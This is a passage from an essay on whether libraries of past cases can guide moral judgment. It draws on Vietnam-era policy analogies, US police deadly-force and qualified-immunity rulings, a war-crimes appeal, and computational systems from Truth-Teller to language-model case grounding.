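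The doctors often lacked clear paradigms. They did not always choose stories because the right answer was obvious, and they had told most of these stories to few people or none. Eight of the 13 sometimes asked colleagues for advice, while two said with regret that they never discussed ethical issues with colleagues. Nobody had tested their private cases the way critics test a published one. This is an argument for a library of shared cases for such doctors to argue about. But the doctors were volunteers, and Braunack-Mayer studied how they talked about their decisions, not how they made them.

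In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson's administration began sustained bombing of North Vietnam and then sent many American ground troops, decisions that killed very large numbers of people. For *Analogies at War* (1992), Yuen Foong Khong used declassified records and interviews with former officials to find out which historical cases the administration had reasoned from. Three were especially important: the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France gave in to Hitler; the Korean War; and Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces defeated the French in 1954.

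Khong concludes that Korea had the most influence. The comparison suggested that North Vietnam was invading the South and that American troops could stop it. It also suggested that China might intervene, as it had in Korea when American forces advanced towards its border. Khong thinks this explains why Johnson chose gradual bombing and a limited ground war over the harsher options available.

George Ball, the under secretary of state, thought his colleagues were wrong to treat Korea as the precedent for Vietnam. In a memorandum of October 1964, he wrote that in Korea the United States had fought with a mandate from the United Nations, in support of a stable government whose people were willing to fight, and against an army that had openly crossed a border. It could count on none of these in South Vietnam. Ball found the French defeat in Indochina more instructive. McGeorge Bundy, the national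 security adviser, replied in his own memorandum that France had been fighting an unpopular colonial war and that the United States was not.

These men had far more experience than Gick and Holyoak's students, but they still disagreed about the precedent. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had been responsible for Far Eastern affairs at the State Department when the Korean War broke out. Ball had worked as a lawyer for the French while they were losing Indochina. Each was most impressed by the case he had lived through. The practice view depends on experience improving people's sense of what is relevant, but here experience seems mainly to have made different precedents vivid to different people.

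A sceptic could reply that the officials had already made up their minds and cited Korea to justify themselves. Khong answers that they used the analogy in private as well as in speeches, and that it fits the particular option they chose, not just the decision to fight. This makes it likely that Korea influenced them, though a study of one set of decisions can't rule out the sceptic's explanation. The American defeat doesn't prove that Ball chose the better case either, since a bad comparison can lead to a correct prediction.

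### Can a library record what is relevant?

Defenders of the storage view have a good reply to the relevance argument. The argument shows only that no library could guide a reader who knew nothing about what matters, and no such reader exists. Recruits already know that a driver's beard is no reason to shoot him, and they don't need a separate ruling about headscarves. The library has to supply only what experienced officers know and recruits don't. Much of that knowledge is about relevance, and the people who compile a library can record it in at least three ways.

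A board can record its reasons, as the board in case B did when it cited the children. It could answer part of Leiter's objection by adding that it cited the children because they were plainly not attackers, and that the same reason would apply to anyone else who plainly wasn't one.

Fuller reasons wouldn't end the argument, though. In 1976, an American court published a long opinion on Karen Quinlan, a woman in a persistent vegetative state whose father wanted to take her off a respirator. Later, New Jersey's judges had to decide whether to keep treating Claire Conroy, who had severe dementia and a feeding tube. *Methods in Bioethics* shows how the Quinlan case could support either answer. A reader who thought the respirator and the vegetative state were crucial would keep treating Conroy, while one who noticed Quinlan's hopeless prognosis and how little the treatment did for her might stop.

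Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, thinks a feature that counts against an act in one case may count in favour of it in another. If so, a list of reasons from past cases would not tell anyone what counts now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prefers a milder view, that we know how features such as lying count in normal conditions, even if strange conditions can reverse how they count. On this view, a library of past cases can teach a recruit what normally matters at a checkpoint, but the recruit would still have to recognise when conditions are not normal.

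Compilers can also set contrasting cases side by side. If two shootings differ only in whether the driver could have seen the warning, and the board reached opposite verdicts, even a beginner can tell what made the difference. Gick and Holyoak's 1983 follow-up study offers encouraging evidence from a related task. Students who compared two stories with the same underlying idea were more likely to use it on the tumour problem without a hint. Strong's use of several paradigms works on a similar principle, as does a method in *The Return of Casuistry* of changing the circumstances of a case one after another until the verdict changes. But Ball's memorandum set out the contrast between Korea and Vietnam about as clearly as any library could, and its first readers, Rusk, Bundy and the defence secretary Robert McNamara, were not persuaded.

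Finally, compilers can build an index that points every reader to relevant cases, as the experimenters' hint did for the students. A heading such as "ignored a warning he may not have understood" would lead an officer at a checkpoint to the case of the fishing boat, whereas an index based on appearances would separate cars from boats. Compilers can also list a case under several headings, so the shooting at the fuel depot could appear under both theft and attack. An officer would then find both lines of cases, but would still have to choose between them.

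An index of past cases is limited by what its compilers think matters. In 1963 Chester Southam, a respected cancer researcher with government funding, and his colleagues injected live cancer cells into 22 frail and confused patients at a New York hospital to test a theory about immunity. Arras writes that Southam and the medical establishment of his day plainly did not think the patients' wishes were morally relevant. If those doctors had compiled a library of research cases, they would have had no reason to include a heading for consent, and a young researcher who read every case might never have thought to ask the patients.

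## What has judging deadly force case by case taught the courts?

American courts have been building a public record of judgments on killings for decades. Each judgment sets out the facts, the verdict and the reasons, and judges who disagree can publish their own account of what mattered. Because the losing side has lawyers, an important omission is more likely to be challenged in court than in Southam's hospital.

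Most of these cases begin when a wounded person, or a dead person's family, sues a police officer for damages. The person suing has to show that the officer violated the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids unreasonable seizures. Courts count a shooting as a seizure.

### From a fence in Memphis to a car door in Houston

In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the Supreme Court considered the death of Edward Garner, a fifteen-year-old who had broken into a house in Memphis and taken ten dollars and a purse. An officer found him at the back fence, was reasonably sure that he was unarmed, and shot him in the head as he began to climb. Tennessee law allowed this, following an old common-law rule that let officers kill any fleeing felon. The judges pointed out that the rule came from a time when nearly every felony carried the death penalty, so a fleeing felon faced death anyway. That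 was no longer true, and they replaced the rule with a narrower one, under which officers may shoot a fleeing suspect only if they have good reason to think he poses a significant threat of death or serious injury to someone.

The test that courts now apply to killings by police comes from *Graham v. Connor* (1989), a case in which nobody was killed. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic who felt an insulin reaction coming on, hurried into a shop for orange juice, saw a long queue and hurried out again. An officer found this suspicious and stopped the car Graham was in. In the struggle that followed, police broke Graham's foot. The Supreme Court held that judges must ask whether the force was reasonable from the viewpoint of an officer on the scene, without the benefit of hindsight. It named three things to consider: how serious the suspected crime was, whether the suspect posed an immediate threat,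 and whether he was resisting or trying to escape. These factors are not a formula, and in a later case about a car chase the court said that judges must "slosh" their way through the facts.

Some judges wanted a clearer rule. In 1992 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas and two neighbouring states, upheld a shooting because of the suspect's last movements, "regardless of what had transpired up until the shooting itself". By 2014 it openly said that it had narrowed the general test in deadly-force cases. Under its "moment-of-threat" rule, a court asked only whether the officer was in danger at the moment that led him to fire.

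That rule was at issue in the Supreme Court's *Barnes v. Felix* (2025). In April 2016, Officer Roberto Felix stopped Ashtian Barnes on a highway outside Houston because the car had unpaid tolls. Barnes said that he did not have his licence and that the car was a rental in his girlfriend's name. As Barnes looked through some papers, Felix told him several times to stop "digging around" and remarked that he smelled marijuana. Barnes opened the trunk from his seat and turned off the engine. Felix told him to get out. Barnes opened the door but started the engine again, and as the car began to move, Felix jumped onto the doorsill. He shouted twice at Barnes not to move and then fired two shots into the car, though his head was above the roof and he could not see inside. Before he died, Barnes managed to stop the car, which had been moving for about five seconds.

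Felix fired his first shot two seconds after stepping onto the doorsill, and the lower courts considered only those two seconds. They ruled for Felix because a man clinging to a moving car could reasonably fear for his life. Judge Patrick Higginbotham wrote the appeals court's ruling and a separate opinion attacking the rule it applied. He said that if he could have considered all the circumstances, he would have found the shooting unreasonable.

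All nine Supreme Court judges rejected the moment-of-threat rule. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the inquiry "has no time limit", because earlier events can make an ambiguous movement look threatening or innocent. Her main example, *Plumhoff v. Rickard* (2014), favoured the police. Officers shot a driver whose car had almost come to a halt after hitting a police cruiser. He had just led six cruisers on a chase at speeds that sometimes passed 100 miles an hour, and he was spinning his wheels to get away again. A judge who saw only the moment when the car had almost stopped might wonder why the officers fired.

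By then nobody in the case defended a strict time limit. Felix's lawyers agreed that courts should consider all the circumstances, which could include earlier events. They argued that the Fifth Circuit excluded only one kind of fact, an earlier mistake by the officer that created the need to shoot. The Supreme Court replied that the lower courts had plainly excluded much more, but it declined to say whether that one kind of fact should count. It sent the case back without deciding whether it mattered that Felix had put himself on the doorsill.

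### One judge, two verdicts

When the case returned to Higginbotham, he was free to consider everything, and in September 2025 he ruled that the shooting was reasonable. His new opinion mentions that "a concurring judge on this panel" had urged the Supreme Court to take up the question. That judge was Higginbotham himself, and the opinion does not explain why he had since changed his mind about the shooting.

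Higginbotham now gave great weight to Barnes's attempt to drive off. Justice Brett Kavanaugh and three colleagues had joined Kagan's opinion but wrote separately about the dangers of traffic stops. They listed what an officer can do when a driver pulls away (let him go, chase him, shoot at the tyres, or grab hold of the car) and found none of these safe. Higginbotham adopted this reasoning. If Felix had stayed on the road, he wrote, Barnes might have run him over or started a high-speed chase in what he called rush hour, though it was a quarter to three. He treated the jump onto the doorsill, which might have counted against Felix, as one of several bad options open to the officer.

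Higginbotham also relied on *Plumhoff*, and his quotation of it shows how a precedent can change in use. The Supreme Court had said that the driver in that case was intent on *resuming* his flight and would *again* pose a deadly threat to others on the road. Higginbotham substituted Barnes's name and replaced the words that meant "resuming" and "again" with ellipses. Those words referred to the five minutes the earlier driver had already spent endangering people. Without them, the sentence applies to anyone who starts an engine when told to get out.

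In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the mother's lawyers, Fomby and Fomby (2026), asked the Supreme Court to hear the case again. They complain that the appeals court replaced one shortcut with another, under which any risk that a driver will flee justifies killing him, and that it ignored how trivial unpaid tolls are. *Barnes v. Felix*, a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that Barnes was not fleeing at all. It contrasts his five seconds of movement with the six-minute chase in one of the leading cases and the speeds of 100 miles an hour in *Plumhoff*, and would class his conduct as a failure to obey an order. The lawyers overstate their case a little, since Higginbotham did discuss the search through the papers, the smell of marijuana and the order to get out. But the main dispute is whether a car that has just begun to move should be treated like one in a car chase, and the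 test that all nine judges endorsed does not settle that.

This is awkward for both views of what a case library can do. Higginbotham had the judgments in *Garner*, *Graham* and *Plumhoff* in both 2024 and 2025, but he reached opposite verdicts on the same shooting, so the stored cases did not determine the answer. He was also among the most experienced readers of such cases, yet he changed his verdict after four senior colleagues described the facts differently. They may have persuaded him that he had been wrong the first time, but he gave no reasons for the change, so later readers can't learn from it.

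The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and its neighbours, treated driving away quite differently in April 2026, when it ruled on a suspected drug dealer who drove off from a police trap. Dixon (2026), in *Case Summaries*, reports that officers in unmarked cars with tinted windows surrounded and rammed his car, and that one of them then shot him in the arm, believing that he was reaching for a gun. He had no gun, and the arm was in a cast. The man said that he had noticed no lights or sirens until his car stopped, and had thought someone was robbing him or trying to kill him. The judges held that on this evidence a jury could find that he was not knowingly resisting the police, and sent the case back. The officers' earlier failure to make clear that they were police affected what his driving away could show about his intent.

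Courts also still disagree about whether officers must be held responsible for danger they helped to create. Higginbotham's ruling lists the appeals courts' earlier positions in a footnote. The Sixth Circuit had said that force may be excessive if the officer unreasonably put himself in harm's way, while the Fourth had called such conduct irrelevant. Judges elsewhere also remain divided under the wider test. When the Sixth Circuit refused in February 2026 to reconsider a deadly-force case that raised *Barnes*, eight of its judges signed one dissent, and there were other dissents, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026).

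### How similar must the earlier case be?

A family that proves a shooting was unreasonable may still receive nothing. Under qualified immunity, a rule that judges devised, an officer does not have to pay damages unless the law at the time clearly forbade what he did. In practice, the family usually needs an earlier decision that ruled against an officer who did much the same thing in similar circumstances.

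In *Zorn v. Linton* (2026), the Supreme Court applied a strict version of the test. A sergeant had used a painful wristlock to lift a protester from the floor of the Vermont capitol. An earlier appeals court decision had dealt with the same hold, also used on protesters who were sitting still. The majority thought that case too different to apply, partly because this sergeant had given warnings, and said that officers are immune unless they could have read the precedent beforehand and known that it forbade their specific conduct. Three justices dissented, saying that the majority was in effect demanding a factually identical case, which the court has repeatedly said is unnecessary.

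This makes precedent work differently than it does in the models, where a court may decide either way when past cases leave a question open. When past cases leave open whether an officer must pay damages, the officer wins. Much therefore depends on how specifically judges describe the facts, since two shootings that look alike in outline nearly always differ in detail.

*Mullenix v. Luna* (2015) illustrates this. One night in 2010, Israel Leija fled from Texas police at up to 110 miles an hour and twice phoned to say that he would shoot at officers. Police laid spikes across the road to burst his tyres. Chadrin Mullenix, a state trooper waiting on a bridge above one set of spikes, decided to try to disable the car by shooting at it, a tactic in which he had no training. His supervisor told him to wait and see whether the spikes worked, although it is disputed whether Mullenix heard this.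 Mullenix fired six times, and four bullets hit and killed Leija.

The appeals court asked whether an officer may kill a fleeing suspect who does not pose a sufficient threat to anyone. Under *Garner* the answer was clearly no, so the court denied Mullenix immunity. The Supreme Court called that description far too general. It asked whether any earlier case forbade shooting a reportedly drunk fugitive who was driving at high speed, had threatened to shoot police, and was moments away from an officer stationed under the bridge. It found none, so it granted Mullenix immunity. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, the only dissenter, chose different details. She wrote that Mullenix fired less than a second before the car reached spikes put there to stop it, and that she could see nothing he gained by shooting first. On that description, the principle in *Garner* was enough to deny him immunity.

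All three descriptions are accurate. The appeals court's description leaves out nearly everything an officer on the bridge would have been thinking about, and it almost settles the question by assuming that the threat was insufficient. The Supreme Court's description includes Leija's threats but not the spikes. More detail doesn't necessarily make a description fairer, because someone still has to choose which details to include.

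In *Kisela v. Hughes* (2018), police in Tucson answered a call about a woman hacking at a tree with a kitchen knife. They found Amy Hughes holding a large knife about six feet from another woman, who turned out to be her housemate. Hughes did not respond when they told her at least twice to drop the knife. Within about a minute of arriving, Officer Andrew Kisela shot her four times through a chain-link fence. She survived. Two other officers had drawn their guns but held their fire, and the housemate later said she had not felt in danger.

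The appeals court had relied partly on a case in which an officer fired a beanbag round at a disturbed man's face. The Supreme Court thought the differences obvious. The earlier man had no weapon and no bystander near him, and police had been watching him for about forty minutes, whereas Hughes had a knife and was within reach of someone. The court gave Kisela immunity without deciding whether he should have fired. Sotomayor, dissenting again, described a woman who stood calmly with a knife at her side, had committed no crime known to the officers and had threatened nobody. The beanbag case was close enough on her description, because there too the police had met a disturbed person who was not attacking anyone.

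### A hatchet at twenty-five feet

The fullest recent argument over similarity comes from the Fourth Circuit. In July 2023 Charles Byers, who had a schizoaffective disorder, walked about fourteen miles from a Richmond jail to look for his parents' house. Residents reported that he had tried to enter homes nearby. Officers found him barefoot, with a hatchet at his side, and repeatedly told him to drop it. He backed away, asked Corporal Gordon Painter whether he had a big enough gun, and told the officers to "come get" the hatchet. Byers was about twenty-five feet away and glancing over his shoulder when Painter fired three shots. Byers turned and ran, and Painter shot him in the back.

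Judge Barbara Keenan (2026), in *Margaret Byers v. Gordon Painter*, held for the majority that Painter was not immune. She was ruling before trial, so she had to accept the parents' account except where the police video flatly contradicted it. The lower court had also refused immunity, but it had followed the old approach and considered only the moment of the shooting. Keenan considered the whole encounter, as *Barnes* required, and reached the same result.

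Keenan relied on *Hensley v. Price*, in which deputies killed a man who came towards them holding a handgun pointed at the ground, shortly after hitting his daughter in front of them. He never raised the gun, and the Fourth Circuit held that a jury could find the shooting unreasonable. In a later case, *Knibbs v. Momphard*, the court added that ignoring an order to drop a weapon does not justify deadly force unless the person also makes some threatening movement with it. Keenan wrote that Byers had made no such movement, and that his case was, if anything, easier than the earlier ones, because a hatchet is less dangerous than a gun at twenty-five feet.

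Chief Judge Albert Diaz, dissenting, read the same two cases and found no warning in them. He thought it important that the man in *Hensley* was at his own home and that the deputies never told him to drop the gun or stop, whereas Byers was on other people's property and ignored at least fifteen commands. The man in *Knibbs* had not taunted anyone. Diaz also rejected the comparison of weapons, saying that courts do not ask which of two suspects was more dangerous. But the result model of precedent depends on such comparisons, and it is hard to see how else an officer facing a hatchet could take warning from a case about a gun.

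Diaz and Keenan disagreed even about what the camera had recorded. Diaz saw Byers raise the blade towards the officers just before he said "come get it". Keenan saw him tilt it slightly, and thought that a jury should decide what the movement meant. If it was a threat, the parents can no longer rely on *Knibbs*. Anyone who filed the shooting in a case library under "no threatening movement" would already have sided with Keenan.

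Diaz ended by saying that the court had never forbidden deadly force against someone who holds a dangerous weapon at close range, disobeys more than a dozen commands, moves towards passing bystanders, lifts the weapon so that the blade faces the officer, and challenges the officer to take it. He was right, but a list of facts that long would distinguish a case from almost any precedent. *Barnes* may unintentionally make such lists longer. If courts can consider everything that happened before a shooting when judging whether it was reasonable, each case will have more facts that a later judge can find missing from the next one.

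Neither judge considered Byers's illness when weighing the force. Mental illness is not one of the three considerations in *Graham*, and Painter may not have known about it, because the dispatcher had mentioned only an attempted break-in and vandalism. He could see, though, that Byers was barefoot and behaving oddly. *Temporal Standards in Police Use-of-Force Analysis* (2026), an article in a psychiatry journal, cites research finding that people with serious mental illness are 11.6 times as likely as others to experience police force. According to the article, courts may ask psychiatrists after *Barnes* whether an officer had reasonable alternatives. If they do, a person's mental illness may come to count for more.

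### Fair warning

The best defence of the immunity rule is that it is unfair to make someone pay for breaking a law he could not have known. The judges had months and still split two to one on whether the precedents covered Painter, who had less than two minutes. The Supreme Court has said that precise precedents matter especially in force cases, because officers find it hard to tell how a general standard of reasonableness applies to the situation they face. This makes sense for the system as a whole. An officer can learn very little in advance from a test that considers everything, so any warning has to come from decided cases. Supporters add that officers who expected to lose lawsuits over honest mistakes might hesitate when they ought to act.

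But the argument for warning assumes that officers learn from judgments, and they may not be taught about the cases. The argument is also weakest when the wrong is obvious. An officer doesn't need to have read a case about a man with a hatchet to know that it is wrong to shoot a wounded man in the back as he runs away. The Supreme Court accepts that general principles are enough in "obvious" cases. Keenan held that Painter's last shots were such a case, while Diaz did not consider them separately from the earlier shots.

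A second objection is that judges use one standard of similarity to excuse officers and another to condemn them. Higginbotham cleared Felix relying partly on *Plumhoff*, although a five-minute chase is not much like a car that moved for five seconds. If Barnes's mother had used such a distant precedent to show that Felix should have known better, she would almost certainly have lost. The difference is partly deliberate, since the immunity rule gives officers the benefit of the doubt. Still, anyone who treated the results as a collection of moral judgments would be misled. Kisela's immunity means only that earlier law did not clearly forbid what he did. Readers can easily mistake it for a finding that he was right to shoot, particularly if courts stop deciding that question.

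### Two hundred metres

A definite number would avoid much of this argument, and judges at the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used one. In August 1995 the Croatian army retook the Krajina region from Serb rebels in Operation Storm. Over two days its artillery shelled Knin and three smaller towns, which contained both military targets and civilians. The tribunal later tried Ante Gotovina, the general who commanded the attack in that area. His order to put the towns under artillery fire could have meant firing at the military targets in the towns or at the towns themselves.

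The trial judges inferred what the gunners had aimed at from where the shells landed. They reasoned that if a shell fell within 200 metres of a military target, the gunners might have been aiming at that target and missed. They took shells that fell further away as evidence that the gunners had been firing at the town itself. The judges found too many of these to explain by error, concluded that the attacks on all four towns were unlawful, and in April 2011 sentenced Gotovina to 24 years in prison for this and other crimes.

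In November 2012, all five appeal judges agreed that the trial court had been wrong to adopt the 200-metre margin, because it had not based the figure on any evidence. Accuracy depends on the weapon, the range and the weather. The trial judges had said they lacked the evidence to make findings on some of these for each town, yet they applied the same margin to all four. Three of the five appeal judges then decided that the remaining evidence could not prove the shelling was unlawful. They thought some distant shells might have been aimed at moving soldiers or vehicles, and they acquitted Gotovina. The two dissenters thought the court still had to weigh the rest of the evidence properly, including Gotovina's order, and one of them, Fausto Pocar, complained that the majority never said what the correct standard was.

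The majority had good reason to reject the 200-metre figure. It may be too strict for old rocket launchers fired from long range, and it is far too generous for a guided shell. It might also have come to be treated as a permission. Molina was hesitant when he named six or seven ducats, but that hesitation was lost once Escobar compiled his opinion. Similarly, a commander could have read the trial judgment as allowing him to drop shells up to 200 metres from any barracks, whoever lived there.

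But the appeal judges put nothing in its place. A commander planning to shell a town now knows to keep records, because a court will want evidence about the guns he used that day, but he still does not know how many shells can miss, or by how far, before a lawful attack becomes a crime.

Gotovina's gunners had also fired twelve shells at the apartment building where Milan Martić, the Krajina Serb leader, was thought to live. The trial judges accepted that disrupting his command had military value, but held that the risk to civilians in a residential area was excessive. The appeal judges objected that the trial court had neither compared that value concretely with the danger nor made any findings about who was hurt. They made no comparison of their own, so the judgment is also no help to a later commander on the harder question of how much danger to Martić's neighbours a small chance of hitting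 him would have justified.

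## Can a machine find and apply the right precedent?

Experienced judges can reach opposite verdicts on the same shooting from the same precedents. A computer might be more consistent, because it can compare a new case with every old one in the same way. Researchers have been writing programs that reason from moral cases since the 1990s. Each program needs a way to identify which similarities matter, and for a long time people had to provide it.

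### Comparing two dilemmas

Bruce McLaren and Kevin Ashley of the University of Pittsburgh built Truth-Teller, a program that compares pairs of dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (McLaren and Ashley, 1995) describes one such pair. Victor, a young lawyer, must decide whether to tell a client that he has never handled the kind of complex transaction the client needs. Terry coaches a children's baseball team and discovers halfway through the season that the star player is three months over the age limit.

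The program can't read these stories, so someone first has to encode each one as a list of the people involved, their relationships, the actions open to the person deciding, and the reasons for each action. The relationships come from a list of about 80. The reasons belong to a hierarchy that the researchers based on Sissela Bok's book *Lying*, with fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm at the top.

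Truth-Teller then works in four steps. First it matches the reasons in one case with those in the other. Victor's client has a right to know about his inexperience, and the opposing teams have a right to a game played by the rules, so the program files both reasons under fairness. Next it adjusts their strength, rating Victor's reason as stronger because a client depends on a lawyer more than opposing players depend on Terry. It then selects the points worth making for each side, and finally writes them up in English. In Terry's favour, it wrote that honesty would set the children an example, and that Victor's motives for honesty were partly selfish, since candour might earn him goodwill.

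The researchers also paired Victor's case with Josh's, in which a murderer asks Josh for the address of the murderer's ex-wife. The program sensibly treated the cases as hard to compare, because a life depends on Josh's answer. Its output also included the obvious point that the woman's family would be quite distressed if the murder occurred.

Five ethicists marked twenty of the program's comparisons out of ten, along with one written by a law professor and one by a graduate student in medical ethics. They were not told which two were written by people. The program's comparisons averaged 6.3 for reasonableness, 6.2 for completeness and 6.1 for sensitivity to context, while the human ones averaged 8.2, 7.7 and 7.8. Two of the program's texts scored higher than one of the human texts on all three measures. This was a respectable start, but two human texts are too few for a firm comparison,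 and they dealt with different pairs of cases. One of the five markers was Carson Strong, whose method of comparing a case with several paradigms had helped inspire the project.

Several markers complained that the program never generated "what if" questions. It treated the facts as fixed, whereas a casuist would change them one at a time to see whether the verdict changed. It also relied completely on whoever had encoded the case. If nobody had recorded that children might learn from Terry's example, Truth-Teller could not have taken it into account.

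McLaren's next program, SIROCCO, searches a library of past cases from the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States. The society has a board that publishes opinions on engineers' ethical problems, citing the society's code and its own earlier cases. A user describes a new problem to SIROCCO as a sequence of events in a restricted vocabulary. The program looks for past cases with similar events and suggests which cases and parts of the code may be relevant, but it leaves the verdict to the user.

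McLaren (2011), in *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning*, explains that programs cannot easily apply abstract ethical principles by formal deduction. SIROCCO instead uses the board's links between principles and facts. If the board has cited the duty to protect the public in a case about an engineer who kept quiet about a dangerous building, the program can suggest the same duty when another engineer keeps quiet about a danger. When McLaren compared the program's suggestions with what the board had cited, SIROCCO did better than an ordinary text search and a version of itself without those links. This is encouraging for the storage view, since the stored links helped with new cases. But the links record the board's judgments about relevance, and the test measured agreement with the board.

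### Borrowing the answer to an old dilemma

MoralDM, a program from Northwestern University, goes further and makes a decision. In *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (2008), Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues wanted it to decide as people do, even when people pass up the option that saves the most lives. Suppose a convoy is taking food to a refugee camp during a famine. Diverting it to a second camp would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. People tend not to divert it.

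The program can decide by rules that the researchers wrote or by analogy. Under the rules, if a choice involves something that a culture holds sacred, such as human life, the program becomes less sensitive to numbers and favors inaction. To decide by analogy, it compares a new dilemma with every dilemma it has already solved, giving more weight to what causes what than to surface details such as trucks. It discards weak matches and takes the choice that most of the remaining cases support. For example, it can settle the convoy's route by analogy with a road safety decision, in which moving funds from one area to another would save 200 lives a year in the second but lose 50 in the first.

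Most of Gick and Holyoak's students needed a hint to make this kind of connection, but they had ordinary stories full of detail. MoralDM's input contains much less irrelevant detail. MoralDM's researchers rewrote the dilemmas in simplified English, and another program, with some human help, turned them into logical statements that contained little besides each dilemma's causes, choices and numbers.

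In a first test, MoralDM made the same choice as the people in published experiments on all eight dilemmas. In a second test, it matched them on 11 out of 12, though the researchers had to encode eight of these by hand because the translation program couldn't handle them. The rules alone settled only eight of the 12. They failed on a dilemma about Israeli settlements, for example, because the program had not been given the information that Israelis might hold the land sacred. Analogy gave the right answer in three of the four dilemmas where the rules failed, once by drawing on a case about a nature reserve.

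The researchers also tried every library they could make from up to seven of the first eight dilemmas. Larger libraries produced more correct answers, mainly because the program more often found a case to reason from. The share of wrong answers also rose, from 18 to 25 per cent, but a change that small could be due to chance.

In these tests, the "correct" decision is the one most people chose, which isn't always the one they ought to have chosen. The researchers stored only MoralDM's correct decisions for later use, which was easy because the psychologists had already published the answers. An army whose program learned from its own decisions at checkpoints would need people to decide which of those decisions were good enough to keep.

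### Learning what counts from verdicts

The philosopher Marcello Guarini trained small neural networks to classify moral cases without giving them any rules. Each training case briefly described one person killing another or letting him die, along with the motive or the consequences, and was labelled morally acceptable or unacceptable. The trained networks could classify many new descriptions. This lends some support to Dancy's view that people can judge well without principles. But Guarini pointed out that people also change their verdicts after comparing cases that seem to conflict, and he thought they might need principles for this. He had also chosen the handful of motives and consequences that his descriptions mentioned, so the experiment did not test whether the networks could separate relevant details from irrelevant ones, such as the colour of the victim's coat.

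Other systems are designed to learn how much each reason weighs. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024), in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, give the example of choosing whether to eat a slice of cake or give it to your hungry niece. You promised your mother that you would eat it, which has a weight of 2, while your niece's hunger has a weight of 3. Either of you would enjoy the cake, which adds 2 to each side. But your niece stole a toy from another child earlier that day, which counts 3 against rewarding her. Simple addition gives 4 for eating the cake yourself and 2 for giving it to her.

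The researchers made up those weights for the example. To learn weights, their system starts with a set of cases whose correct verdicts are known and tries many combinations. It keeps the combinations that reproduce the verdicts best and develops new ones from them, in imitation of natural selection. Their model can also include facts that strengthen, weaken or cancel a reason. This would help with reports of a car bomb, which can count for or against firing.

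This approach is more flexible than a fixed ranking, and people can read the results. But someone has to list the reasons before the system can weigh them. It might learn that the stolen toy matters less than the niece's hunger, but only if someone has listed the theft. GenEth, an earlier system by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, openly divides the work the same way. Experts name the ethically relevant features and decide some sample dilemmas, and the program then derives principles about which features take priority.

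Ilaria Canavotto and John Horty propose building a machine's norms piecemeal, as common-law courts build law. A person decides a particular case and gives a reason, and Horty's reason model turns that decision into a ranking of reasons that the machine must respect. Nobody has to foresee every conflict, many people can contribute decisions, and anyone can inspect the rankings. Alcaraz and colleagues cite Canavotto and Horty for the point that, by contrast, nobody can easily tell what norms a system has learned if it learns only from data.

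A checkpoint adviser of this kind, with cases A and B in its memory, could settle the case with the bomb report. It could refer the family's car to an officer, since neither precedent decides that case, and then store his ruling. This division of labour seems good when the list of factors is adequate. But if an ambulance arrived and the list had no factor for ambulances, the adviser would classify the case as one it could settle and would not refer it to the officer.

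### Letting a language model choose

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can read a case in its original wording. This makes them the first machines that could plausibly judge relevance themselves.

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested them on two tasks. One was to decide whether moderators should keep or remove a comment in one of three Reddit communities. The other was to rate how toxic a social media post was, from 1 to 5, as one of two groups would rate it. Both groups had seen toxic posts, but only one had been the target of them.

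The method has three steps. First, a program retrieves the 15 past cases whose text is closest in meaning to the new one. Next, a person or a language model marks each case as a precedent or as not applicable. The verdicts on the chosen precedents then determine the new verdict. For comparison, other participants and the same models decided cases using written guidelines.

In four of the five groups, precedents gave more accurate results than guidelines. The gain was between 16.0 and 23.3 percentage points when people chose the precedents, and between 20.8 and 32.9 points when language models did. The exception was "Am I the Asshole", a community where people ask others to judge their behaviour. Chen and Zhang suspect that precedents helped less there because its moderators tend to be lenient when in doubt.

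The people who chose precedents also gave their own verdict, which could differ from the one the precedents implied. In the four groups where the method worked, these free verdicts were not significantly better than verdicts based on guidelines. Reading 15 similar cases and picking out the ones that applied improved the outcome in these groups only when the precedents were binding. In the fifth group, where the method did not work, free verdicts beat guideline-based ones by 20 points.

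A model in this experiment does make a relevance judgment, and the result supports the storage view more than any older system's results do. But Chen and Zhang counted a verdict as accurate if it matched what the group had already decided. That measure is sensible for a community that wants consistent moderators, though it doesn't test whether the community's standards are good. A program that used the rulings of seventeenth-century confessors in this way might very accurately predict that they would let a gentleman kill a man over a slap.

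The first step also limits the second, because the model can choose only from the cases the search finds. Chen and Zhang found that results were erratic when the search returned only one or three cases. They think the closest texts may sometimes be similar without being relevant. Retrieving more cases helped up to a point, but the number needed varied between groups. An officer who searched for a car at a checkpoint might therefore need to read further down the list to find the fishing boat case, if the search returned it at all.

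### Who chooses the dimensions?

That experiment used existing cases. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe a way to build a library where few cases exist, so that it can guide a chatbot. They tried the early stages on requests for legal advice. They collected 33 questions, many from an online forum. One was about the owner of a mobile game company who sells users' data and wants a legal strategy. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed whether a chatbot should give a specific answer, speak only in general terms, ask for more information or decline. They also named the facts that would affect their choice. For the games company, these included where it operates and whether any players are children.

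GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, then wrote new versions of the questions that varied those facts. In the final stage, members of the public rate how appropriate or harmful each possible answer would be, and correct any versions that make no sense. The method can produce contrasting cases much faster than lawyers could write them, but the model varies only what the experts told it to vary.

Caputo (2026) thinks this is the method's main weakness. His essay, *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares the theory of how judges should decide cases with AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems follow human values. One approach to alignment is Constitutional AI, in which the developer trains a model on written principles. Caputo likens this to Ronald Dworkin's theory that judges should interpret the law in its best moral light. He compares the use of cases with Cass Sunstein's account of legal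 reasoning, in which people who disagree about principles can still agree about particular outcomes and argue by analogy from them.

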